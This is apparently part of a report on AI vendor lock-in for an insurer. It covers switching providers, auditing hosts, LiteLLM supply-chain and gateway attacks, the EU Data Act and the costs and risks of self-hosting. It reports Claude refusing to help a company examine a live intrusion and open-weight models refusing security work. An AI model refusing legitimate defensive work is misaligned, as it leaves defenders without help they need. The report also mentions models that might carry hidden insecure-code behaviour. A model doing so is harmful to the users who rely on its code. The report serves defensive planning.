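The easiest way to prepare for a change of provider is to use a common request format, and OpenAI's is the safest choice. Li and colleagues tested 18 providers of open-weight models and found that, on average, 12.2 of them offered a given model through an interface compatible with OpenAI's, but only 3.6 through one compatible with Anthropic's. A program that uses only Anthropic's format can therefore be moved to fewer providers.

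Providers with compatible interfaces still report failures differently. Some providers in the study returned a success code with an empty answer, or with an error message in place of the answer. A program that checks only the code would treat this as a valid reply and never switch to its second provider. When Fable 5 disappeared, Willison's script received a 404 error, which means that something does not exist. Many programs retry or switch providers only after a timeout or an overload, so the insurer should add missing models and empty answers to those triggers.

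Companies that fine-tune can keep the result if they start from an open-weight model and train an adapter. LoRA, the most common method, leaves the original weights unchanged during training. For a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 numbers, it trains two thin matrices, one of 8,192 by 16 and one of 16 by 8,192, and adds their product to the original. The two contain 262,144 numbers, compared with 67 million in the full matrix, so the adapter is a small file that the customer can download and take to any host that runs the same model and accepts adapters. It doesn't work with other models because its numbers are corrections to one particular set of weights. The training examples can be reused to fine-tune other models, so a customer should keep a copy regardless of which provider it trains with.

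The insurer needs to use its second provider regularly. It might send that provider 2 percent of ordinary claims every day and all of them for one afternoon each quarter. This reveals expired keys, prompts updated for only one model, and rate limits that are too low. An insurer that normally handles 1,000 claims a minute, at 10,000 tokens each, could move only a fifth of its work to Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's Start tier. An emergency is a bad time to ask for a higher limit, because the provider's other new customers will be asking too.

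Using two providers greatly improves availability if their failures are unrelated. If each is down for 0.5 percent of the year, or about 44 hours, both will be down together for only about 13 minutes. But if a tenth of those hours come from a shared cause, such as an outage at a cloud company both use, the joint downtime rises to more than four hours. The insurer should therefore ask both providers where their machines are before it pays for the second.

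Customers of small developers can use escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of the model's weights and software and gives it to the customer if the developer goes bankrupt or ends the service. Buyers of business software have used such arrangements for decades. The leading AI developers have little reason to agree to one, since the weights are their most valuable secret. A government order against a model might cover the copy in escrow too. Customers would also have to run the model themselves, which brings its own risks.

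### Why the same model differs between hosts

Open-weight models offer some protection against lock-in because many companies sell them, but switching hosts can change the service. Each host chooses its own numerical precision, maximum prompt length and default settings for generating text. Li and colleagues found that most hosts of popular models charged within 5 percent of the official price, while speed, reliability and context length varied much more. Some hosts had fewer than 0.3 percent slow responses across more than a million requests, while others came close to 5 percent with less traffic. A host with a short context window may be cheap and fast but unable to process the insurer's longest claims.

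These differences can also benefit customers. For about 1.5 million requests to Qwen3-32B, sending each one to a suitable host cut the bill by 37.8 percent, from 7,355 to 4,577 yuan. Several of the researchers work for AI Ping, which offers such routing, and their comparison did not measure whether the cheaper answers were as good.

*DiFR* (2025) tested whether hosts run what they advertise. Its researchers sent the same 2,000 prompts to five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B, with randomness turned off, and compared the returned tokens with those a trusted copy of the model would choose. Small differences in arithmetic can change a token even on honest hosts, so the researchers also measured how much the trusted copy's output changed at lower precision. Groq's service fell within the range they expected from its advertised settings, while those of Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed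 more from the trusted copy. The researchers stress that a larger difference indicates a different configuration, not necessarily worse answers.

A host that secretly serves a different model might recognize test prompts and answer them with the real one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that is meant to prevent this by looking like normal use. For each prompt, the customer gets one answer from the host and many from a trusted copy of the model, scores them all, and records where the host's answer ranks. If the host is running the same model, the ranks spread evenly over many prompts. If they bunch together, the host is probably running something else, such as a version compressed to 4 bits per number. The method works only for open-weight models because the customer needs a trusted copy.

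Unofficial resellers are a bigger worry. *KBF* (2026) identifies models by the limits of their knowledge, without needing their weights, and tested 42 model offerings on eleven reselling platforms. Twelve offerings did not match the advertised model. Claude Opus 4.6 failed on 7 of the 10 platforms that sold it and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 3 of 11, while GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash passed everywhere. The two Claude models were the most expensive in the sample, so the obvious explanation is that some resellers sell a cheaper model under the Claude names. The test can't prove intent, and the results are weak evidence about established hosts.

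The insurer should therefore run its own test cases on every host, even when the model's name stays the same, and repeat a small sample each week. Li and colleagues found that hosts' speeds changed within weeks of a model's launch, so a good result doesn't stay valid for long.

### Attacks on LiteLLM

Gateways make switching easier by holding the keys to every provider in one place. They can also pool customers' caches, as the tests of LiteLLM and OpenRouter showed. In 2026, attackers targeted LiteLLM in at least three ways.

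Attackers had compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used to check their code automatically. The developers believe this exposed the credentials for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI, the public index from which most Python programmers install software. On March 24, the attackers uploaded two altered versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), these versions searched the machine for cloud credentials, database passwords, Kubernetes tokens and other secrets, then sent what they found to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own. The second version also added a file that Python runs every time it starts, so it could steal secrets even if nobody used LiteLLM.

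LiteLLM says the two versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, which is probably more accurate because PyPI runs the index. The altered versions had more than 119,000 downloads in that time. Downloads overstate the number of victims, since one company's automatic systems can install a package hundreds of times a day. Still, the recruiting company Mercor, whose customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, told Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected.

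Two simple habits would have protected most of them. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installations fetched whatever version was newest. Customers who had specified a version in advance were safe, as were users of LiteLLM's official container, which specifies one for them. PyPI also recommends a "cooldown", a setting that ignores versions newer than a chosen age, such as three days. The altered versions were available for less than three hours, so a three-day cooldown would have blocked both. A cooldown also delays urgent fixes, so customers need a way to let those through.

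Other attackers broke into running gateways. Microsoft (2026) investigated a case that probably combined two flaws. One let anybody with a login run commands through a function for testing tool connections, and the other, in a library that LiteLLM uses, let attackers skip the login. Once inside, they proceeded roughly as follows:

1. They read the gateway's environment variables, the settings it received at startup. These contained the keys to model providers, LiteLLM's master key and the password to its database.
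2. They used the password to copy the tables of models and virtual keys, the keys that the gateway issues to its own users.
3. They installed software for mining cryptocurrency and removed other criminals' miners.
4. They added their own login key to the machine, so that they could return after the company had fixed the flaws.

The intruders could then send requests in the company's name to every provider it used, and each stolen key would add its own bill.

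Replacing stolen keys is necessary but may not be enough. In a related attack on RAGFlow, a program for searching documents with language models, Microsoft found that intruders had added code that copied each provider key as somebody entered it. A company in this position has to rebuild the machine before entering new keys, or the intruders will get those too.

The third weakness was careless gateway setup. Wiz found that nearly one in ten publicly reachable LiteLLM gateways still accepted the default key, according to Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026). Wiz also found that versions before 1.84.0 could let people reach connected tools with any made-up token. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* reports that attackers tried single-character tokens on a decoy Wiz had put on the internet.

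Microsoft advises companies to protect a gateway as they would their most sensitive store of secrets. They should keep its management pages off the internet, keep provider keys in a dedicated secrets service, and give each team a virtual key with its own spending limit. This effort makes sense for a company with dozens of applications. An insurer with two providers and a few applications may be better off without a gateway, since its developers can write code for both providers' formats and give each application only the keys it needs.

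### What the EU Data Act changes

European customers also have a legal right to leave. The EU Data Act's switching rules have applied since September 12, 2025. Pinsent Masons' *The New Switching Regime* lists high charges for moving data out, lengthy procedures and incompatible systems among the barriers the rules target. According to PYMNTS, a customer can end its contract on no more than two months' notice, and the provider must normally complete the move within another 30 days. From January 12, 2027, most providers may no longer charge for switching.

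The rules cover infrastructure, platforms and software that companies sell as services over the internet. Rented GPU clusters clearly qualify. Model APIs probably do too, because they give customers on-demand access to shared computing, but lawmakers wrote the Act with ordinary cloud services in mind. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that providers must judge their own duties against an uncertain standard until regulators or courts settle several questions. One is how much a provider must do to help customers get "functional equivalence", meaning comparable results from the new service. Nobody can promise that for a language model, because the new model will answer differently.

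The customer's right to take its data is useful mainly for uploaded files, stored conversations and training examples. It probably doesn't cover the fine-tuned weights of a closed model, because the Act protects providers' trade secrets. The insurer could export its vectors but would still need the old embedding model to use them.

The ban on switching charges will save customers of AI models very little. The insurer's documents take up roughly 40 gigabytes as text, and its vectors add another 123. At 9 cents a gigabyte, a typical price for moving data out of a large cloud, the transfer costs about $15, compared with $60,000 of staff time for checking answers and rewriting prompts. Companies with huge stores of images or recordings have more to gain. Google has already responded with a service that waives fees for moving data between clouds in the EU and the UK. TechRound reports that the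 service covers 21 Google products.

The European Commission has proposed amendments that could weaken the rules somewhat by exempting smaller providers and custom-made services, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Taylor Wessing, another law firm, explains that the exemption for custom-made services would apply to contracts from before September 12, 2025 and would not cover rented infrastructure. A model that a provider adapted to one bank's needs under an old contract might qualify, but a standard API would not. Even exempt services would have to phase out switching charges.

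The amended text would also expressly allow proportionate penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early. This could matter more to large customers than the ban on charges, because the penalty may cancel out much of what the ban saves them. The European Law Institute's *ELI Response Proposed Revisions to the Digital Omnibus* lists clearer customer rights and a more transparent rule on charges among the most urgent corrections.

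The Data Act helps customers who want to leave a provider, but it doesn't oblige the provider to keep serving them. It would not have given Windsurf more capacity or kept Fable 5 online in June 2026. Its three-month switching process is also too slow to help a customer who loses access to a model in an evening.

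## Does running the model yourself remove the risks?

Running the model yourself removes some of the risks. An insurer that runs an open-weight model on its own machines no longer sends claims to a provider, and nobody else can raise the model's price or switch it off. But the insurer also takes over the provider's security work, which many people who run model servers do badly.

### Which adversaries disappear

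| Adversary | What disappears | What remains or is new |
|---|---|---|
| Another tenant | Strangers in the same batch and cache | Colleagues who may not read each other's files; neighbours on the network if the machines are rented |
| Eavesdropper | Traffic to a provider over the internet | Traffic from branch offices and staff at home |
| Thief of keys | The provider's bill | Theft of computing time, and of any secrets the server can reach |
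| Provider or its staff | Their access to prompts, and their power to stop the service | The insurer's own administrators, and the owner of a rented server |
| Court or government | Orders to the provider in other people's lawsuits | Orders to the insurer itself, and bans on a model |
| Authors of model files | Nothing | A hostile file, which the insurer now has to catch itself |

Self-hosting protects against the provider better than against any other adversary. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier et al., 2026) lists several incidents from November that a self-hosting customer would have avoided. A breach at Fireworks affected Cursor, Notion and Uber. Some providers did not practise the zero data retention they advertised, and OpenRouter removed 125 endpoints that it had listed as zero-retention.

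### Model servers that anyone can use

Ollama is a popular program for running open-weight models on one's own computer. It doesn't require a password, which is fine while it accepts requests only from the same machine, as it does by default. But an owner who tries to share it with colleagues may accidentally open it to everyone.

A self-hosted model server is easy to expose by accident. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* that Ollama's own example for Docker, a common program for running containers, makes the server reachable from other machines. Blocking access with ufw, a widely used Linux firewall tool, doesn't help because Docker routes traffic around ufw's rules. An administrator can therefore believe the server is closed when it isn't.

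Several teams have counted open servers. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Mysterium VPN, which sells a product for private connections, found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints. Only 2 percent of them used HTTP authentication, a password check by the web server. Some of the others may still be protected, since an application can have its own login page instead.

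SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security company, did a more thorough survey with Censys, which scans the internet. The resulting report, *Silent Brothers*, counts 175,108 Ollama servers over 293 days. More than a third appeared only once, while 13 percent accounted for three quarters of sightings, so the lasting problem is probably a core of about 23,000 machines. Many of the servers were on home and telecom networks, and most ran small, compressed models. They are often hobbyists' computers, so they are weak evidence of how safely an insurer would run its own model.

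SentinelLABS considers tool calling on open servers the most serious danger, because a stranger could use the model to read files or run programs. It found that 48 percent of the servers advertised tool calling. But this only means that their models can call tools, and the survey did not establish how many owners had connected any.

The risks of running a model yourself depend heavily on the software's defaults. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) found 320,102 public LLM services in April 2025. In samples of these services, Ollama servers answered more than 80 percent of requests sent without a password. Open WebUI, a chat interface that people often put in front of Ollama, answered fewer than 2 percent, either because it checked logins or because only its web page was public. The total of 320,102 probably overstates the number of machines, since 6,206 of the services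 shared two internet addresses.

Cornelißen reports that the security company Rapid7 examined the model lists of 7,675 open Ollama servers on November 10, 2026 and found signs of outside access on 4,209 of them, or 54.8 percent. Most signs were harmless-looking entries that somebody had left as markers. On 55 servers, entries contained paths to files such as the system's password store, so somebody had tried to read those files, but Rapid7 could not tell whether they succeeded. Also, 79 percent of the servers listed a model that runs in Ollama's cloud. If the owner had logged in, a stranger could use that model through the owner's account, so people who host their own server can still get an unexpected bill.

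An insurer that makes this mistake would have little time to notice it. In *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network*, Lenhard (2026) describes 14 decoy servers that his fraud-detection company put online in October. The first malicious request arrived within five hours, and 426,832 requests followed in four weeks. Only about 6 percent of the visiting addresses asked a model to write anything, and most of the traffic came from people cataloguing what the servers offered. In June, Sysdig described an attacker who used other people's exposed models to power an automated hacking tool.

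*Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Censys saw exposed AI infrastructure increase by 63 percent in nine months. None of these surveys gives a failure rate, because scans don't detect the servers that owners have properly closed. The surveys show that self-hosting often goes wrong, but not whether it does so more often than hosting by a provider.

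### Flaws that let outsiders run code

Even a properly configured server can be vulnerable. In 2026, researchers disclosed several flaws in serving engines and the programs used with them that let an attacker run code on the server.

| Software | How the attacker gets in | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, February | A link to a malicious video | The server runs a model that accepts video |
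| vLLM before 0.22.0, June | A malicious model on Hugging Face | The operator loads it |
| SGLang, CVE-2026-5760 | Commands hidden in a model file | The operator loads the file, and somebody uses the function for ranking search results |
| SGLang 0.5.10 to 0.5.22, October | A request to a debugging address | The operator has switched that address on |
| LMCache, October | A request over the network | Its server is reachable from other machines |
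| llama.cpp, November | A request to the part that spreads a model over several machines | That optional part is running and reachable |

The video flaw combined two mistakes. Operating systems place programs at random positions in memory so that attackers don't know where to aim, but vLLM's error messages for broken images revealed one of these positions. A specially made video could then write past the end of the memory set aside for it and make the server run the attacker's commands. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates the flaw critical because an attacker needs no login or help from a user. A standard vLLM installation doesn't require an API key, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) states that the attack is feasible even with keys turned on.

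Model files are the other main way in for attackers. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026), vLLM relied on an "assert" statement to keep a model from loading dangerous code. Programmers use these statements to catch their own mistakes, and Python skips them in its optimized mode, so they are a poor security check. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2010* (2026) records another vLLM flaw that ran code from a model's repository during loading. In SGLang, attackers could hide commands in the chat template, the pattern that turns a conversation into one long text. VPNCentral's *Malicious GGUF models could give attackers RCE on SGLang inference servers* reports that SGLang's developers had not replied to the disclosure's coordinators by the time it was published. Files that store the weights only as numbers don't solve this, because the template and settings come with them.

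The remaining flaws depend on optional parts. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-111391* (2026) describes the SGLang debugging address, which accepted commands without a password. Version 0.5.22, which extended protection against late-arriving cache data, still had this flaw. The flaw in LMCache, which stores and shares KV caches for engines such as vLLM, had no fix when The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) appeared. llama.cpp's developers, however, released a fix two days before the disclosure, according to Faisal's *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (2026).

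NEAR AI found in November that attackers had used flaws of this kind. In August, Arghire (2026) reported in *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* that hackers were stealing passwords and keys through MLflow, a program for tracking models.

### Why serving engines are hard to secure

Developers built these engines to be fast inside a trusted network. Their parts exchange large amounts of data, and a password check between them adds work that seems pointless if nobody else can connect. The engines also have to open complicated files from strangers, including images, videos and models, often in the same process that holds all users' prompts.

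The software also changes quickly, because operators want each new model on the day it appears. vLLM's *Release v0.28.0* contains 584 changes by 270 people, 76 of them new to the project. SGLang had more than 150 releases in under three years, about one a week. An insurer may break its own service if it installs new versions without testing them, but testing each one first means it will always be behind the latest release.

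SGLang 1.0, released on December 4, 2026, should make updates less risky. LMSYS promises that later 1.x versions won't remove or rename a documented setting without an earlier warning, except for features marked as experimental. If an operator's configuration uses a setting that version 1.0 has removed, the server won't start and reports the replacement, if there is one. LMSYS has yet to release its written policy on how long old features will last.

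SGLang has replaced its gateway with a new router that can't yet handle encrypted connections or limit how fast each user sends requests. An insurer that relied on the old gateway for either has to put another program in front to do that job before it upgrades.

Self-hosting changes who can reach these flaws and who has to fix them, but it doesn't create them, since commercial hosts run the same engines. The insurer has an advantage because it can restrict its server to a few internal programs, while a commercial host must accept requests from any paying customer. The insurer should also block outgoing connections except to the few sources the server needs, which stops the server from fetching a stranger's model and makes it harder for an intruder to send data out. But if claimants submit videos, one of those videos could still trigger the video flaw, even if no outsider can connect to the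 server directly.

### What it costs

Suppose the insurer rents a server with eight NVIDIA H200 processors for $3 per processor per hour, or $17,280 for 30 days. The server can read 20,000 input tokens a second or write 2,000 output tokens a second. The rent and reading speed are assumptions, while the writing speed is close to Cloudflare's best result for Kimi K2.6 on H200s. A claim with 10,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens takes 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 seconds, so a server in constant use handles 4,800 claims an hour at half a cent each.

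Cloudflare charges $1.40 per million input tokens for GLM-5.3. If output costs three times as much, a claim costs 1.61 cents there. The insurer breaks even on rent when

utilisation = 0.5 / 1.61 = 31 percent

Compared with Claude Opus 5.5, which costs 5 cents for the same claim, 10 percent is enough. But the insurer also needs staff to run the server and a second server in case the first fails. With $20,000 a month for staff, the total is $54,560 a month, however many claims there are.

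| Claims a month | Hosted open-weight model | Opus 5.5 | Two rented servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $1,610 | $5,000 | $54,560 |
| 1 million | $16,100 | $50,000 | $54,560 |
| 3 million | $48,300 | $150,000 | $54,560 |

Even at 3 million claims, the insurer pays more than it would pay a host for an open-weight model. At larger volumes, running the model itself becomes cheaper only if the work is spread out. Suppose 1,000 claims arrive every minute during office hours, or 10.56 million a month. Answering each one immediately takes 13 servers that are idle three quarters of the time. With a spare and the same staff, they cost about $262,000, compared with $170,000 at the host. If the claims can wait until night or the weekend, four servers and a spare can process them for about $106,000.

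The savings over Opus also depend on the open-weight model being as accurate. At 3 million claims, the insurer saves about 3.2 cents per claim. If a mistake takes a claims specialist six minutes to correct, at $80 an hour, it costs $8, so one additional mistake in every 250 claims cancels the saving.

### Depending on whoever releases the weights

The best open-weight models in late 2026 are Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones. This gap may not matter for sorting claims, and the insurer can check by running its own test cases. It matters more for difficult work. Nanos and colleagues judged that the open-weight models they used for security research didn't match the leading closed ones in reasoning, reliability or technical depth.

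They needed the open-weight models anyway, for the same reason Hugging Face did during the July 2026 intrusion, when Claude refused to help examine the attack. A company under attack can't wait for a provider to approve an exception, so it has a strong reason to keep a model that no provider controls. Open-weight models can refuse too, though. In the SemiAnalysis tests, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 often refused to build working demonstrations of known flaws. DeepSeek V4 was more willing, but sometimes produced code that didn't work. A company can at least retrain an open-weight model that refuses, or try several in advance and keep the most useful one.

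American lawmakers worry about the same models for another reason. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026) describes a report by the Republican chairs of two House committees. The report names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor as users of Chinese models, calls the trend a security risk and warns that removing the models later would take years. The chairs want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

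How dangerous a model is depends on what it can do. Weights on a server without outside connections can't send claims to China by themselves. The model could still have trained behaviour that nobody has noticed, such as writing insecure code in certain situations, and no inspection can reliably rule this out. This is a much bigger concern for a company whose model writes software than for one whose model summarizes claims for a person to read.

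The warning about removal seems too pessimistic for a single well-prepared company, since the insurer in the earlier example could change models in about seven weeks. The warning is more believable for the economy as a whole, where companies have trained the models further and built them into products that others rely on.

Self-hosting therefore replaces dependence on a provider with a looser dependence on a few developers. SentinelLABS found that Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the top three model families by every count it made. A developer can't take back a model the insurer has already downloaded, but it can stop releasing new ones, and a government can forbid their use. The insurer should keep test results for a second model from a different country. This would also provide much of what Hugging Face and the House chairs both want, which is a capable model that stays available in a crisis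 and comes from a supplier they trust.

### Between a shared service and a private server

Many customers will be better off with dedicated capacity, an option between a shared service and running the model themselves. The provider reserves processors for one customer and usually charges by the hour. The insurer then shares no batches or cache with other customers, and their traffic doesn't slow it down. The provider still patches the engine, but it can still read the prompts and end the service. The insurer pays for idle hours, so the break-even calculation applies here too.

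In a private cloud deployment, the insurer runs the model in its own account with a cloud company. The cloud company manages the building, hardware and hypervisor, while the insurer manages the inference engine and decides what to log. The insurer can switch the machines off at night, but it can restart in the morning only if the cloud company has enough spare machines. Confidential computing can reduce what the cloud company's staff can see.

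Renting machines also means relying on the provider's security practices. On one cluster that SemiAnalysis tested, the provider had a single key that gave it full control of every server without a password. Anyone who stole that key would have had the same control, even though the servers had only one tenant. The insurer should ask who holds such keys before it signs, and remove the keys if the contract allows.

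The insurer can also divide its work by sensitivity, sending medical claims to a private server and windscreen claims to a cheaper shared service. Software that sorts claims by reading them will make mistakes. If 200,000 claims a month contain medical details and the software recognizes 98 percent of them, 4,000 still go to the shared service. It is safer to sort claims by where they come from, so that everything from the injury department goes to the private server, whatever the text contains. The insurer must do the sorting on its own machines, and when the private server is down, sensitive claims should wait instead of moving automatically to the shared service.
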